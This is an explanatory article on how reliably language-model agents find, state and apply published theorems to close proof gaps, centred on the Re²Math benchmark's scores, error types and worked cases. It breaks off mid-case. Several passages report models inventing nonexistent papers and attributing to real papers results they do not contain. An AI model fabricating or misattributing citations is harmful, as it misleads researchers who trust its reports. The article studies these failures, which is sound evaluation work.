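# How reliably language-model agents complete proofs with theorems from the literature

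## How an agent fills a proof gap with a published theorem

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a file reader or a proof checker. Mathematicians use such agents to write proofs. When a step in a proof relies on a published theorem, the agent has to find a source for the theorem, state it correctly and use it only where it applies. Its reliability at this now matters in practice because agents work on research problems as well as exercises. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that produced all the mathematical content of a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

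### Proof gaps and cited theorems

A proof is a chain of statements, each of which follows from earlier statements, definitions or established results. A *proof gap* is a step that needs a result not yet proved in the text. The *tool* is the theorem, lemma, estimate or criterion that closes the gap. For example, a pupil finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle cites Pythagoras' theorem without proving it. The theorem has a hypothesis (the triangle has a right angle) and a conclusion (the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest). Citing it for a triangle with angles of 50, 60 and 70 degrees would be a mistake, even if the pupil quoted the theorem correctly.

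Contest problems need few outside results. Feng and colleagues point out that solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad usually span only a few pages and rely on standard theorems from the high-school curriculum. Research papers often run to dozens of pages and draw on advanced techniques from a vast literature. Authors cite known results because proving them all again would obscure the new argument. Language models have much less training text on these specialised results, which Feng and colleagues think is probably why the models' grasp of advanced subjects remains superficial.

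### What an agent adds to a language model

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software other than the model. By itself, a language model only continues a given text, one word or word fragment at a time. If the continuation contains a request in a fixed format, such as a literature search for "quasi-complete local ring", the harness runs the search and appends the results to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and may request another search or ask to open a file.

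A language model without tools produces a theorem, a paper's title and a page number all from patterns learned in training. In *Re²Math*, a benchmark of proof gaps from published papers, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that a theorem stated from memory does not show who proved it or whether its hypotheses match the proof at hand. An agent can open the source document and check both, so its citation need not rest on memory alone.

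### The workflow

Suppose a proof has shown that, for a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, the values fₙ(x) approach 0 at every point x as n grows. The next line states that the integrals ∫fₙ, the areas under the graphs, also approach 0, but nothing so far in the proof justifies this.

The agent first works out what the missing result has to do. It reads the setting, the theorem the author wants to prove and the lines just before the gap, then writes a short description of what is needed, such as "a result that allows the author to take the limit inside the integral". Lyu and colleagues instruct models to describe this role without naming a theorem or an author, and they reject descriptions that only match the topic. In this example, "use measure theory" would be on topic but too vague to guide a search.

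The agent then turns the description into a search query. Scholarly search engines mostly match words, so the query has to use terms that other authors would have used, perhaps "interchange of limit and integral, pointwise convergence". The proof's own notation doesn't help, because a symbol like fₙ has a meaning specific to that proof. The instructions in *Re²Math* call for a query made up of mathematical objects, standard terminology and named properties, and short enough for a keyword search.

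The search returns a list of titles, authors, venues and snippets, and the agent has to choose a source before reading any of the sources themselves. A textbook on integration probably contains a theorem that fills this gap, but a paper with "convergence of integrals" in its title could be about numerical methods.

After opening the document, the agent looks for the theorem and copies or restates it. Either is easy to get wrong, because a theorem in a textbook may depend on a convention stated forty pages earlier ("all functions in this chapter are non-negative"). The restatement has to preserve the hypotheses, the range of every parameter, each "for every" and "for some", and the exact strength of the conclusion. If the document contains no usable statement, the agent should return nothing.

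Last, the agent checks that the theorem applies. It finds where the proof establishes each hypothesis and compares the theorem's conclusion with the line that needs support. Designers often give this job to a separate run of a model. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source proving system of the same name, in which the verifier receives the problem and the finished proof but none of the reasoning that led to it. But in early versions of the system, which used the same model in separate calls to write and check proofs, the checker often missed subtle flaws.

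### Grounding and sufficiency

The outcome of the workflow is a *source–tool pair*, written (d, K), where d is a scholarly document and K is a theorem-like statement taken from it. Lyu and colleagues judge the pair by two tests. *Grounding*, written Ground(d, K), equals 1 if d really contains K, word for word or in a mathematically faithful restatement, and 0 otherwise. *Sufficiency*, written Suff(K | context, step), equals 1 if K justifies the step, given what the proof has already established. For that, the hypotheses of K must hold at that point in the proof and its conclusion must be strong enough to close the gap. The pair counts only if

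Ground(d, K) = 1 and Suff(K | context, step) = 1.

This condition does not depend on which source the human author cited. If the same theorem appears in a journal article, a survey and several textbooks, the agent may return any of them. It may also return a different, stronger theorem, provided the proof meets that theorem's additional assumptions. The agent may not return the paper that contains the gap unless that paper states or proves the theorem independently of the step in question, because otherwise the agent could cite a claim as its own justification.

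Grounding identifies a statement's source but doesn't establish that the statement is true, because papers in journals and on preprint servers contain errors, as Liu notes. An agent that faithfully copies a false theorem passes the grounding test, and if the false theorem happens to fit the step, the theorem can pass the test for fit too.

### A worked example: swapping a limit and an integral

Most mathematicians would fill the gap about the functions fₙ with Henri Lebesgue's *dominated convergence theorem*. Suppose the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … approach a function f at every point x, and a single function g with a finite integral *dominates* them, meaning that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and every x. Then the integrals ∫fₙ approach ∫f. The theorem also requires a technical condition, which every function below satisfies.

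Let fₙ equal n on the interval (0, 1/n) and 0 everywhere else. The region under its graph is a rectangle of width 1/n and height n, so ∫fₙ = 1 for every n. For any x greater than 0, fₙ(x) is 0 once n reaches 1/x, because the whole rectangle then lies to the left of x. For x at or below 0, fₙ(x) is always 0. So the functions approach 0 at every point, as the proof has established, and the integral of the limit is 0. But the limit of the integrals is 1, so the line that the author wanted to justify is false.

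The theorem is sound, so one of its hypotheses must fail, and it is the one about g. At each point, g must be at least as high as the tallest rectangle there. Between 1/2 and 1 that height is 1, so the area under g is at least 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2 the height is 2 over a width of 1/6, which adds at least 1/3. In general, between 1/(k+1) and 1/k the height is k over a width of 1/(k(k+1)), which adds at least 1/(k+1). The total area is at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound, so no function with a finite integral dominates the sequence.

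An agent that cites a textbook for the dominated convergence theorem at this step therefore returns a pair with Ground = 1 and Suff = 0. The book exists and contains the theorem, which the agent quotes correctly. Sufficiency can't be judged from the citation alone, because the same pair would be valid if the nth function instead equaled 1 on (0, 1/n). The function that equals 1 on (0, 1) and 0 elsewhere would then bound all of them and have integral 1, and their integrals, 1/n, would approach 0.

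A step can be true even when a hypothesis of the theorem fails. Let the nth function equal 1/n on the interval (n, n+1) and 0 elsewhere. Its integral is 1/n, which approaches 0, so the swap is correct. But the area under any ceiling is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is again infinite, so the theorem does not apply. In this case the agent should look for another argument. For the tall thin rectangles, no argument exists, and the agent should report that the step fails.

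Models do make this mistake. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a study of errors in model-written proofs, has a category called "hidden assumption", and one of its examples is the exchange of a limit and an integral without a proof of uniform convergence. (Uniform convergence, in which the functions close in on their limit everywhere at once, is another condition that permits the swap on a bounded interval. The rectangles violate it too.)

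### Four kinds of error

Instead of wrongly citing dominated convergence, an agent could invent a source, such as an article on "limits of concentrating integrals" with made-up authors and page numbers. Feng and colleagues report a real case in which their model, without internet search, answered a question about knots by citing "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent paper, for which it supplied two authors, a journal, a volume and a page range.

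How often models cite nonexistent references depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave 500 research-level questions, mostly from lists of open problems, to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small open model. A second model judged that 38% of the answers contained references that appeared not to exist. The share fell to 7% when the prompt required the model to make a real attempt at the problem and mark unresolved steps. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) could not confirm any invented citations in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, though eight proofs are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

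An agent can also cite a real source for a statement the source does not contain. In the example, the agent would cite a genuine textbook for the claim that whenever functions approach a limit at every point, their integrals approach the integral of the limit. The book's similar theorem includes the condition about g. Without that condition the claim is false, and the pair fails the grounding test. Feng and colleagues report that internet access was not enough to stop their model from inventing papers. Extensive training in using search substantially reduced these inventions, but the remaining errors shifted towards this subtler kind. In one answer about the divisors of whole numbers, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" on prime factors that the paper does not contain.

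An agent can also cite a real theorem whose hypothesis the proof does not meet, as in the rectangles example. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, calls this "theorem misapplication" and defines it as invoking a theorem "without verifying its prerequisites or while violating them". This definition also covers proofs that fail to check a hypothesis that does hold. For example, a proof might apply dominated convergence to the functions of height 1 without mentioning the integrable bound the theorem requires. That step is true, but the proof is incomplete.

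Misapplied theorems are hard to spot from the wording of a proof. In one of the eight proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the model applied an integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika to an integral with an extra twist, although the theorem covers only the untwisted case. Their detector looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and passed suspicious sentences to a second model. It missed this error because the proof contained no such phrase. Checking that the citation was real would not have caught the error either.

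Finally, a real statement may apply and still prove too little. *Fatou's lemma* applies to functions that are never negative, such as the rectangles. If the functions have a limit at every point and their integrals also have a limit, then the integral of the limit function is at most the limit of the integrals. For the rectangles this gives 0 ≤ 1, but the proof needed an equality. The pair has Ground = 1 and Suff = 0, as it does for dominated convergence, but here every hypothesis holds and the conclusion is too weak.

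The verifier in QED makes five checks on every citation. It opens the link and compares the title and authors, which exposes invented sources. It also looks for the statement at the cited place and compares it word for word, which exposes sources that don't contain it. These four checks only require comparing texts. The fifth, whether the proof applies the result correctly with all its conditions satisfied, takes mathematical reasoning, and a model can go wrong there as easily as it did when writing the proof. An and colleagues try to make this check easier by requiring the prover to write out the exact theorem and verify each condition in the text. When they dropped this format in trials on two probability problems, the prover cited results without stating them precisely, and in some attempts it misstated a theorem in a way that made its application invalid. Proof assistants such as Lean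 go further, because a small trusted program checks every step of a formal proof. In the rectangles example, the program would not accept the use of dominated convergence until someone supplied the function g and a proof that its integral is finite.

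## A controlled benchmark: Re²Math

Errors in individual proofs show that models misuse published theorems, but not how often. To measure this, *Re²Math* (Lyu et al., May 2026) tested seven language models on the same 200 proof gaps under the same conditions. For each gap, a model had to return a source–tool pair. The main score, *ToolAcc*, is the share of gaps for which the pair was grounded and sufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 7.0%, and the other six scored between 1.0% and 3.5%.

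The test allows much less searching and reading than an agent can do in practice, which probably lowers the scores. But some of the successes are doubtful, because the model seems to have taken the missing theorem from the same paper that contains the gap.

### Where the gaps come from

A citation in the middle of a proof often marks a gap that the author filled from the literature. Lyu and colleagues built a largely automatic pipeline that uses language models to find such citations in the proofs of published papers' main theorems. It skips citations that only give background or history. For each remaining citation, it cuts the proof off just before the cited result appears and keeps up to five of the preceding blocks of text, such as sentences or displayed formulas. It adds a summary of the paper's setting and the theorem being proved. It also stores the statement the author needed from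 the cited work as a reference answer.

The pipeline produced 860 gaps from 631 papers. The test set contains 200 of them, with 40 from each of five fields: algebra and number theory; analysis and differential equations; combinatorics and discrete mathematics; geometry and topology; and probability, statistics and control. The selection required complete records and a journal article as the cited source, and it ranked the candidates by quality. Because the selection was not random, the scores don't estimate how models would do on proof gaps in general.

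One gap comes from *Approximation Limitations of Pure Dynamic Programming*, in which Jukna and Seiwert (2020) study a common type of algorithm that can only add numbers and take the smaller of two. One of their examples is the assignment problem. Given the cost of putting each of n workers into each of n jobs, the algorithm has to find the lowest total cost of filling every job. Jukna and Seiwert want to show that this takes a very large number of operations, even if the algorithm only has to come within some fixed factor of the lowest cost.

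Their method replaces the costs with a yes-or-no question. If each worker is allowed to do only some jobs, can the allowed pairs fill every job? A circuit of AND and OR gates can answer this. The paper's first main result is that if every such circuit needs more than t gates, no algorithm using at most t additions and minimums can approximate the lowest cost within any finite factor.

If each allowed pair has cost 0 and every other pair has cost 1, the lowest total cost is 0 exactly when the allowed pairs can fill every job. Any approximation within a finite factor must also return 0 in exactly those cases. A sum of two non-negative numbers is 0 only if both are 0, and their minimum is 0 if at least one of them is. So if 0 is read as "true", replacing every addition in the algorithm with AND and every minimum with OR gives a circuit of the same size that decides whether the allowed pairs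 can fill every job.

This result is conditional, so to draw a conclusion about the assignment problem, Jukna and Seiwert still need to know that the AND–OR circuits are large. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that they need at least n^(c·log n) gates for some positive constant c. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n. Razborov's theorem is the reference answer for this gap.

### One query and one source

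In the main test, the model receives the summary, the target theorem and the last few blocks of the proof. It describes what kind of result is missing and then writes a single search query. The test software sends the query to Google Scholar and returns the titles, authors, venues and snippets of the first 20 results. The model may choose one result to open. If the software can obtain the document, the model receives its text, cut to a fixed length. The model then returns a theorem from that document or abstains.

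The search excludes anything published after the citing paper's publication year, so a model can't fill a gap in a 2012 paper with a theorem from 2020. It doesn't exclude the citing paper itself. The software stores the results of each query, so others can recompute the scores even after Google Scholar changes.

Lyu and colleagues switched off the models' own browsing and research tools. These tools differ between companies in how they rank pages, open files and retry failed searches, so a test that allowed them would measure the whole product. *Re²Math* is meant to isolate the model's own choices of what to look for, which source to use and which theorem to take from it.

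Any source that passes both tests counts. For the assignment problem, a textbook that states Razborov's theorem or a later article with a stronger bound would count.

### The scores

The table gives each model's results on the 200 gaps. "Need described" is the share of gaps for which the model's description before the search matched a stored description of the missing result's role. "Cited source found" is the share for which the source the author cited was among the 20 search results. The interval after ToolAcc is the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result on 200 gaps. The last column is calculated from the counts that Lyu and colleagues report.

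| Model | Need described | Cited source found | Grounded | ToolAcc | 95% interval | Grounded statements that were also sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 10.5% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.2–11.4% | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 4.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 6.0% | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 1.4–6.4% | 6 of 50 (12%) |
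| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 29.0% | 2.5% | 1.1–5.7% | 5 of 58 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 0.8–5.0% | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 40.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% | 2 of 34 (6%) |

Claude Opus 4.5's interval overlaps with that of every other model except Qwen3-235B Thinking, so its lead over the rest is uncertain. Successes were uneven across fields, although each of the seven models made 40 attempts in every field, for a total of 280 per field. There were 15 successes in probability, statistics and control and 13 in combinatorics, but only two in algebra and number theory, both by Claude Opus 4.5.

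Models that described the need correctly more often did not necessarily succeed more often. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B Thinking did so far more often than the other models, yet Qwen3-235B Thinking succeeded least often. GPT-5.2 rarely matched the stored description but succeeded three times as often as Qwen3-235B Thinking. This may be partly because the matching counts only clear agreement. GPT-5.2's descriptions also matched more often, for 10.5% of gaps, when it saw only the lines just before the gap and no summary of the paper. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the wider context can distract a model from the immediate step.

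Of the 45 successes across all seven models, 42 used a source other than the one the author cited. A test that accepted only the original citation would have rejected them.

### Where the attempts failed

Of the 1,400 pooled attempts, 1,055 (75%) produced no grounded statement, 300 (21%) produced a grounded statement that was insufficient, and 45 (3%) succeeded. Most attempts therefore gave no genuine theorem to check against the step. This differs somewhat from the conclusion of Lyu and colleagues that models "can often find mathematics, but they cannot reliably make it usable". They emphasise failures of fit, in which a model returns a genuine theorem whose hypotheses or conclusion don't suit the step.

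A failure in the 75% may be a false citation, where the model attributed to a source something it doesn't contain, but the model may instead have abstained or chosen a document that the software couldn't open.

Still, poor fit lowers the success rate substantially. If all 345 grounded statements had been sufficient, the rate would have been 25%. If every attempt had instead produced a grounded statement, and these had been sufficient as rarely as the real ones were, it would have been 13%. The 25% figure overstates what checking hypotheses more carefully could achieve, though. If a model has opened a paper with no suitable theorem, a careful check can only lead it to return nothing, which scores zero on ToolAcc, the same as returning a wrong theorem.

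For someone writing a proof, a genuine theorem that doesn't apply is worse than a missing answer, because it can end up in the finished paper, while a missing answer only wastes a little time. The last column of the table is the best guide to this risk. Someone who confirmed only that the theorem was in the cited source would still have had an unusable theorem in 71% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and in 92% with Grok 4.

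### Giving the model the right paper

Lyu and colleagues also ran a supplied-source test to separate searching from reading. They skipped the search, gave the model the paper that the human author had cited, and told it that the paper contained the theorem. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, succeeding on 9 of 71 gaps (12.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 5 of 67 and GPT-5.2 on 5 of 71. Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B Thinking each succeeded on 2 of 74, and Kimi K2 Thinking on 1 of 74.

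These results suggest that better search alone would not solve the problem. But they cover little more than a third of the test set, because the software could obtain at most 74 of the 200 cited sources. The gaps in this subset may be easier or harder than average, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of the main test. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's fall from 3.5% to 1.4% doesn't show that having the right paper made it worse.

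The models may also have failed because of the text they were given. The main test cuts documents to a fixed length, and if the supplied papers had the same limit, a theorem near the end of a long paper could have been missing. The models also read extracted text, in which formulas can be garbled, and couldn't look at the original pages. The cited paper may not always contain the theorem, either. One annotator checked 120 gaps from the collection and found that 10 of the citations didn't supply a tool for the step. The results therefore don't show how many failures came from poor mathematical judgment and how many from the text.

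### How far to trust the judge

A language model outside the group of seven scored the answers. To judge grounding, it received the returned theorem, the source's name and the passages that overlapped most with the theorem. This makes an invented theorem easy to spot. But those passages might not include a convention stated much earlier in the source, so the judge could miss a dropped hypothesis.

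The same model judged sufficiency from the proof context, the returned theorem and the reference answer. It was instructed to accept other theorems that close the gap. Seeing the reference answer could still bias the model against an unfamiliar approach, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict with such answers.

Re²Math checked its judge on 175 answers, including all 45 successes. A single annotator confirmed judgments that an assistant had prepared, which is a weaker check than having several experts label the answers independently. The annotator agreed with the judge about grounding in all 156 comparable cases and about sufficiency in 153. In the other three, the judge accepted an answer that the annotator rejected. Correcting these would lower Claude Opus 4.5's score from 7.0% to 6.5% and GPT-5.2's from 3.0% to 2.0%.

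One of the three is the gap about the assignment problem. GPT-5.2 returned Jukna and Seiwert's own conditional result, and the judge accepted it even though it had been given Razborov's theorem as the reference answer. The result is true and relevant, but it assumes what the proof still has to establish at that point. None of the other models filled the gap either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking searched for work by Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir, who had proved a lower bound that applies to algorithms that find the exact minimum but not to approximation.

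GPT-5.2 also returned the citing paper's own target theorem when the gap needed a formula about splines from outside the paper. In the third case, the proof needed a theorem about the limit of a random process, but Claude Opus 4.5 returned only an assumption about the process.

### Successes that may come from the citing paper

Lyu and colleagues present a gap about Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle, as a clear success for their scoring method. The gap comes from *Two-dimensional Brownian random interlacements* (Comets and Popov, 2018), which studies random paths in the plane that never enter a disk of radius 1. Five models filled the gap without finding the source the paper cites.

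A particle starts at a point x outside the disk but inside a larger circle of radius R, and we keep only the paths that reach the larger circle before the disk. The proof requires that, up to the moment they reach the larger circle, these paths have the same probabilities as the paths of a second process. The second process is the original one reweighted so that paths that touch the disk get weight 0 and every other path gets weight ln|y| / ln|x|, where y is the particle's current position and |y| is its distance from the centre.

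The two descriptions agree because both multiply the probability of each surviving path by ln R / ln|x|. By a standard formula, the particle reaches the larger circle first with probability ln|x| / ln R, so keeping only the paths that do so means dividing their probabilities by this number. The reweighting gives the same factor because every surviving path ends on the larger circle, where |y| = R.

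Every model except GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned this statement, and all five took it from a source called "Two-dimensional Brownian random interlacements", which is the title of the paper that contains the gap. The statement is Lemma 2.1 of that paper, where Comets and Popov prove it in a few lines. The models therefore appear to have found the citing paper.

The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues describe 11 successes in their case studies, and in 10 of them the title of the chosen source matches that of the citing paper, in some cases in shortened form. The ten include the five answers about Brownian motion and GPT-5.2's rejected answer about the assignment problem. The remaining four come from three papers:

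- Koenig (2018), in *Non-null-controllability of the fractional heat equation and of the Kolmogorov equation*, proves as a main result the theorem that DeepSeek V3.2 returned. The model's source carries the paper's later title. Because the benchmark takes its gaps from the proofs of main theorems, this answer could be circular.
- Zheng, Li and Fan (2025), in *Some Turán-type results for the signless Laplacian spectral radius*, describe the reference answer for their gap as a new result of their own. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both returned it, and they could hardly have found it in earlier literature.
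- Bellamy and Schedler (2019), in *Symplectic resolutions of character varieties*, call the fact that their proof needs "well known" and refer to another paper for it. Claude Opus 4.5 may simply have restated that sentence.

The benchmark's rules allow some of this, since they accept the citing paper for a result that it establishes independently of the gap. The answers about Brownian motion can count because Lemma 2.1 has its own proof, but a restatement of Bellamy and Schedler's sentence should not. The judge would have had difficulty applying the rule, because its listed inputs don't include the identity of the citing paper. The annotator separately flagged two more answers, one by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by Qwen3-235B Thinking, whose sources matched the citing paper or its title.

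Without the ten doubtful successes, the total would fall from 45 to 35 out of 1,400, or 2.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's score would fall from 7.0% to 5.5%. The true effect could be larger, since the case studies cover only 11 of the 45 successes. But they were chosen as illustrations, so we can't assume that nine in ten of the other successes are also doubtful. The citing paper can also lower a score. For the Brownian motion gap, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its only choice on a source with the same title as the citing paper and returned nothing useful.

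These successes are weak evidence of how much an agent would help with a new proof, because a paper still being written has no published version in which to find the missing theorem.

### Newer models and freer search

*Re²Math* doesn't test agents the way they normally work. An agent that finds nothing with its first query can usually try different words, open several papers and follow their references. The developers of the seven models have also released stronger ones since. The score of 7.0% therefore doesn't show what the best agents can achieve now.

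Lyu and colleagues accept that their test underrates agents with more freedom. They defend the restrictions by arguing that live search results change and companies don't disclose how their search tools work, which would make it hard to tell why one system beat another. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a ByteDance Seed benchmark for reasoning about new scientific information, controls access to documents for similar reasons.

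This defence justifies using the benchmark to compare models, but not to predict how well they would perform in practice. Allowing more searches would probably reduce the share of attempts that ended without a grounded statement, which was 75%. It would help less with theorems that don't fit, although an agent that recognises a bad fit could look for another source. The objection about search doesn't apply to the supplied-source test, though the one about newer models still does.

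Lyu and colleagues propose a separate test with browsing, in which each system would have to report its searches and the pages it opened. Such a test would need to block the citing paper. Lyu and colleagues warn that free browsing would reward models for finding the paper a gap came from by matching phrases, and several models seem to have done this with a single query. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives 7.0% as the best score, and no later run with newer models or freer browsing appears to have come out under the benchmark's name.

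## Worked cases: wrong source, wrong theorem, missing hypothesis

Re²Math's scores measure how often the models failed but not why. For a selection of gaps, Lyu and colleagues also list each model's query, the source it chose and the verdict on the statement it returned. Seven of these cases follow. In three, no model opened a source with a suitable theorem. In the other four, at least one model did, and the difficulty was picking out the statement that fitted the proof.

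Lyu and colleagues picked the seven cases to illustrate particular failures, so the cases don't show how often attempts fail in general. Across them, 21 of the 49 attempts (43%) produced a grounded statement and five (10%) succeeded, compared with 25% and 3% in the full test. Four of the five successes may have come from the citing paper itself.

### A gluing theorem for Steinberg groups

An *elementary matrix* xᵢⱼ(a) has 1s on the diagonal, the number a in row i and column j, and 0s elsewhere. These matrices obey a few standard rules whatever the values of their entries, such as x₁₂(a) times x₁₂(b) equals x₁₂(a + b). The *Steinberg group* consists of formal products of the symbols xᵢⱼ(a), where two products are equal only if these rules turn one into the other.

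Some products equal the identity matrix even though the rules don't reduce them to it. One is the fourth power of x₁₂(1)x₂₁(−1)x₁₂(1). The three factors multiply to a quarter turn, so four repetitions give the identity. The group K₂(R) consists of all such products for matrices with entries in a ring R, a number system such as the whole numbers or the polynomials.

Lavrenov, Sinchuk and Voronetsky (2021), in *On the A¹-invariance of K₂ modeled on linear and even orthogonal groups*, prove that for many rings R, K₂ stays the same when the matrix entries may also be polynomials in a new variable t. Their proof checks five axioms, of which they describe a gluing property as the hardest. In the simple version for polynomials, an expression that is both a polynomial in t and a polynomial in 1/t must be a constant. Similarly, under the axiom, an element of K₂ that comes both from polynomials in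 t and from polynomials in 1/t must come from R alone. For the matrices described here, they cite a theorem from Tulenbaev's *The Steinberg group of a polynomial ring* (1982; English translation 1983).

Six of the seven models searched for the "Tulenbaev lifting" property of Steinberg groups, and DeepSeek V3.2 searched for "K-homotopy invariance root system". Tulenbaev's paper wasn't among the first 20 results for any of them, and no model opened a source.

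Lyu and colleagues blame the search engine, since the queries came close to standard terminology and the paper is old and may be poorly indexed. But the lifting and gluing properties are different. *On centrality of even orthogonal K₂* (2016) defines the lifting property as the existence of a certain map between Steinberg groups, and Lavrenov and colleagues use it to verify a different axiom. None of the listed queries uses the gluing result's other name, "Horrocks theorem", which appears in the title of Lavrenov and Sinchuk's paper on related groups, *A Horrocks-Type Theorem for Even Orthogonal K₂*.

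The search engine probably contributed too. According to Lyu and colleagues, even searching for "Steinberg group polynomial gluing property" may not bring up a usable source. The abstract of Tulenbaev's paper gives only a theorem about when K₂ stops changing as the matrices grow, with no mention of gluing or lifting. An agent allowed to search again might find Tulenbaev's paper by searching for "Horrocks theorem" and following the references in Lavrenov and Sinchuk's paper.

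### Cubic threefolds and a theorem about cones

A *cubic threefold* is the three-dimensional set of solutions of a polynomial equation of degree three. Geometers study it through its *intermediate Jacobian*, a five-dimensional torus that determines the threefold. When the threefold develops a singular point, the torus can degenerate. Geometers add boundary points to the space of these tori to account for such cases.

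They can do this in several ways. One starts from the quadratic expressions that are never negative, such as x² + 3xy + 5y². These expressions form a cone, and each way of cutting it into smaller cones gives a different boundary. Two standard ways to cut it are the *second Voronoi* and *perfect cone* decompositions, which give the same cones for tori of dimension up to three but different cones for dimension five.

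*Complete moduli of cubic threefolds and their intermediate Jacobians* (2015) studies how the map from threefolds to tori extends to singular threefolds. The proof that the extended map lands in the right part of the boundary depends on which cones belong to both decompositions. *Comparing Perfect and 2nd Voronoi decompositions* (2011), by Melo and Viviani, shows that these are exactly the *matroidal* cones, which come from certain matroids. A matroid is a finite set with a list of subsets called bases, which behave like the bases of a vector space. If you remove from one basis any element that a second basis lacks, you can replace it with some element of the second and still have a basis.

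The queries mostly repeated terms from the proof. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for "monodromy intermediate Jacobian cubic threefold". (Monodromy describes how the torus changes as the threefold moves around a singular one.) Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the threefolds, searched for "local monodromy boundary divisors" and opened a number theory paper about a p-adic monodromy theorem. Only Qwen3-235B Thinking included the word "Voronoi" in its query, and it opened no papers.

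Four models chose a source whose shortened title matches that of Casalaina-Martin and Laza (2007), *The moduli space of cubic threefolds via degenerations of the intermediate Jacobian*. Its main theorem is that one boundary of the set of intermediate Jacobians has three nine-dimensional pieces. This is close to the citing paper's subject but doesn't compare the two decompositions. Grok 4 returned a grounded but insufficient statement about the geometry of this boundary.

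In the supplied-source test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both extracted the right theorem from Melo and Viviani's paper, so for these two models at least, the obstacle was finding the paper. A query such as "second Voronoi perfect cone decomposition comparison" would have matched most of its title. To write that query, a model would have had to recognize that this step of a proof about threefolds reduced to a question about cones.

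### Compactness for the Muskat problem

The Muskat problem describes how two fluids that don't mix, such as oil and water, move through a porous material like sand. *Weak Solutions to the Muskat Problem with Surface Tension Via Optimal Transport* constructs a solution as the limit of approximations, and the proof has to show that the approximations converge strongly enough.

Suppose the nth approximation divides a unit square into 2n equal stripes, alternately oil and water, and let ρₙ be 1 in the oil and 0 in the water. As n grows, the average of ρₙ over any fixed region approaches 1/2, so the limit appears to be an even mixture, although each approximation keeps the fluids apart. At every point ρₙ differs from 1/2 by exactly 1/2, so the integral of |ρₙ − 1/2| over the square stays at 1/2. Using this limit in nonlinear terms also gives wrong values, since the average of ρₙ² over the square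 stays at 1/2 while the square of the limit is 1/4.

A *compactness theorem* rules out such behaviour. If certain bounds hold for all the approximations, the theorem guarantees that some subsequence converges strongly, meaning that the integral of |ρₙ − ρ| approaches 0 for some limit ρ. The reference answer is a compactness theorem for thresholding schemes, which move a boundary by repeatedly blurring a region and cutting the blurred picture off at a fixed level.

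All seven models described this need correctly, which happened in none of the other six cases. Six of them then searched for "Aubin–Lions", the name of a large family of compactness theorems that combine control in space with control over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 opened a source on general lemmas of this family. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking opened one about weak solutions of a fourth-order equation. Qwen3-235B Thinking, which searched for "adapted compactness", ended up with a paper on adapted weak topologies, which are used for random processes. Every model except GPT-5.2 returned a grounded statement, and the judge rejected all six statements as insufficient.

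Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to queries that left out distinguishing details, such as the approximation scheme and the type of convergence. But Kimi K2 Thinking's query included "Wasserstein" (a way of measuring distance between densities) and "Muskat", and it did no better than the rest. None of the listed queries included thresholding.

This case is weaker evidence than the others that the returned theorems were unusable. A general compactness theorem can sometimes replace a specialised one if the approximations satisfy its hypotheses, and Lyu and colleagues don't say which hypotheses failed.

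### Positive definite functions on spheres

*Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies* is about spreading out lines through the origin. For N unit vectors x₁, …, x_N in d-dimensional space, the *p-frame energy* is the sum of |xᵢ·xⱼ|ᵖ over all i and j, where xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between xᵢ and xⱼ. The proof reduces a bound on this energy to the case p = 2, where it uses a theorem of Isaac Schoenberg.

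A function f is *positive definite* on the sphere if the sum of cᵢcⱼf(xᵢ·xⱼ) over all i and j is nonnegative for all unit vectors xᵢ and real numbers cᵢ. Schoenberg proved that a continuous f has this property exactly when it is a sum of nonnegative multiples of *Gegenbauer polynomials*, a standard sequence of polynomials for each dimension.

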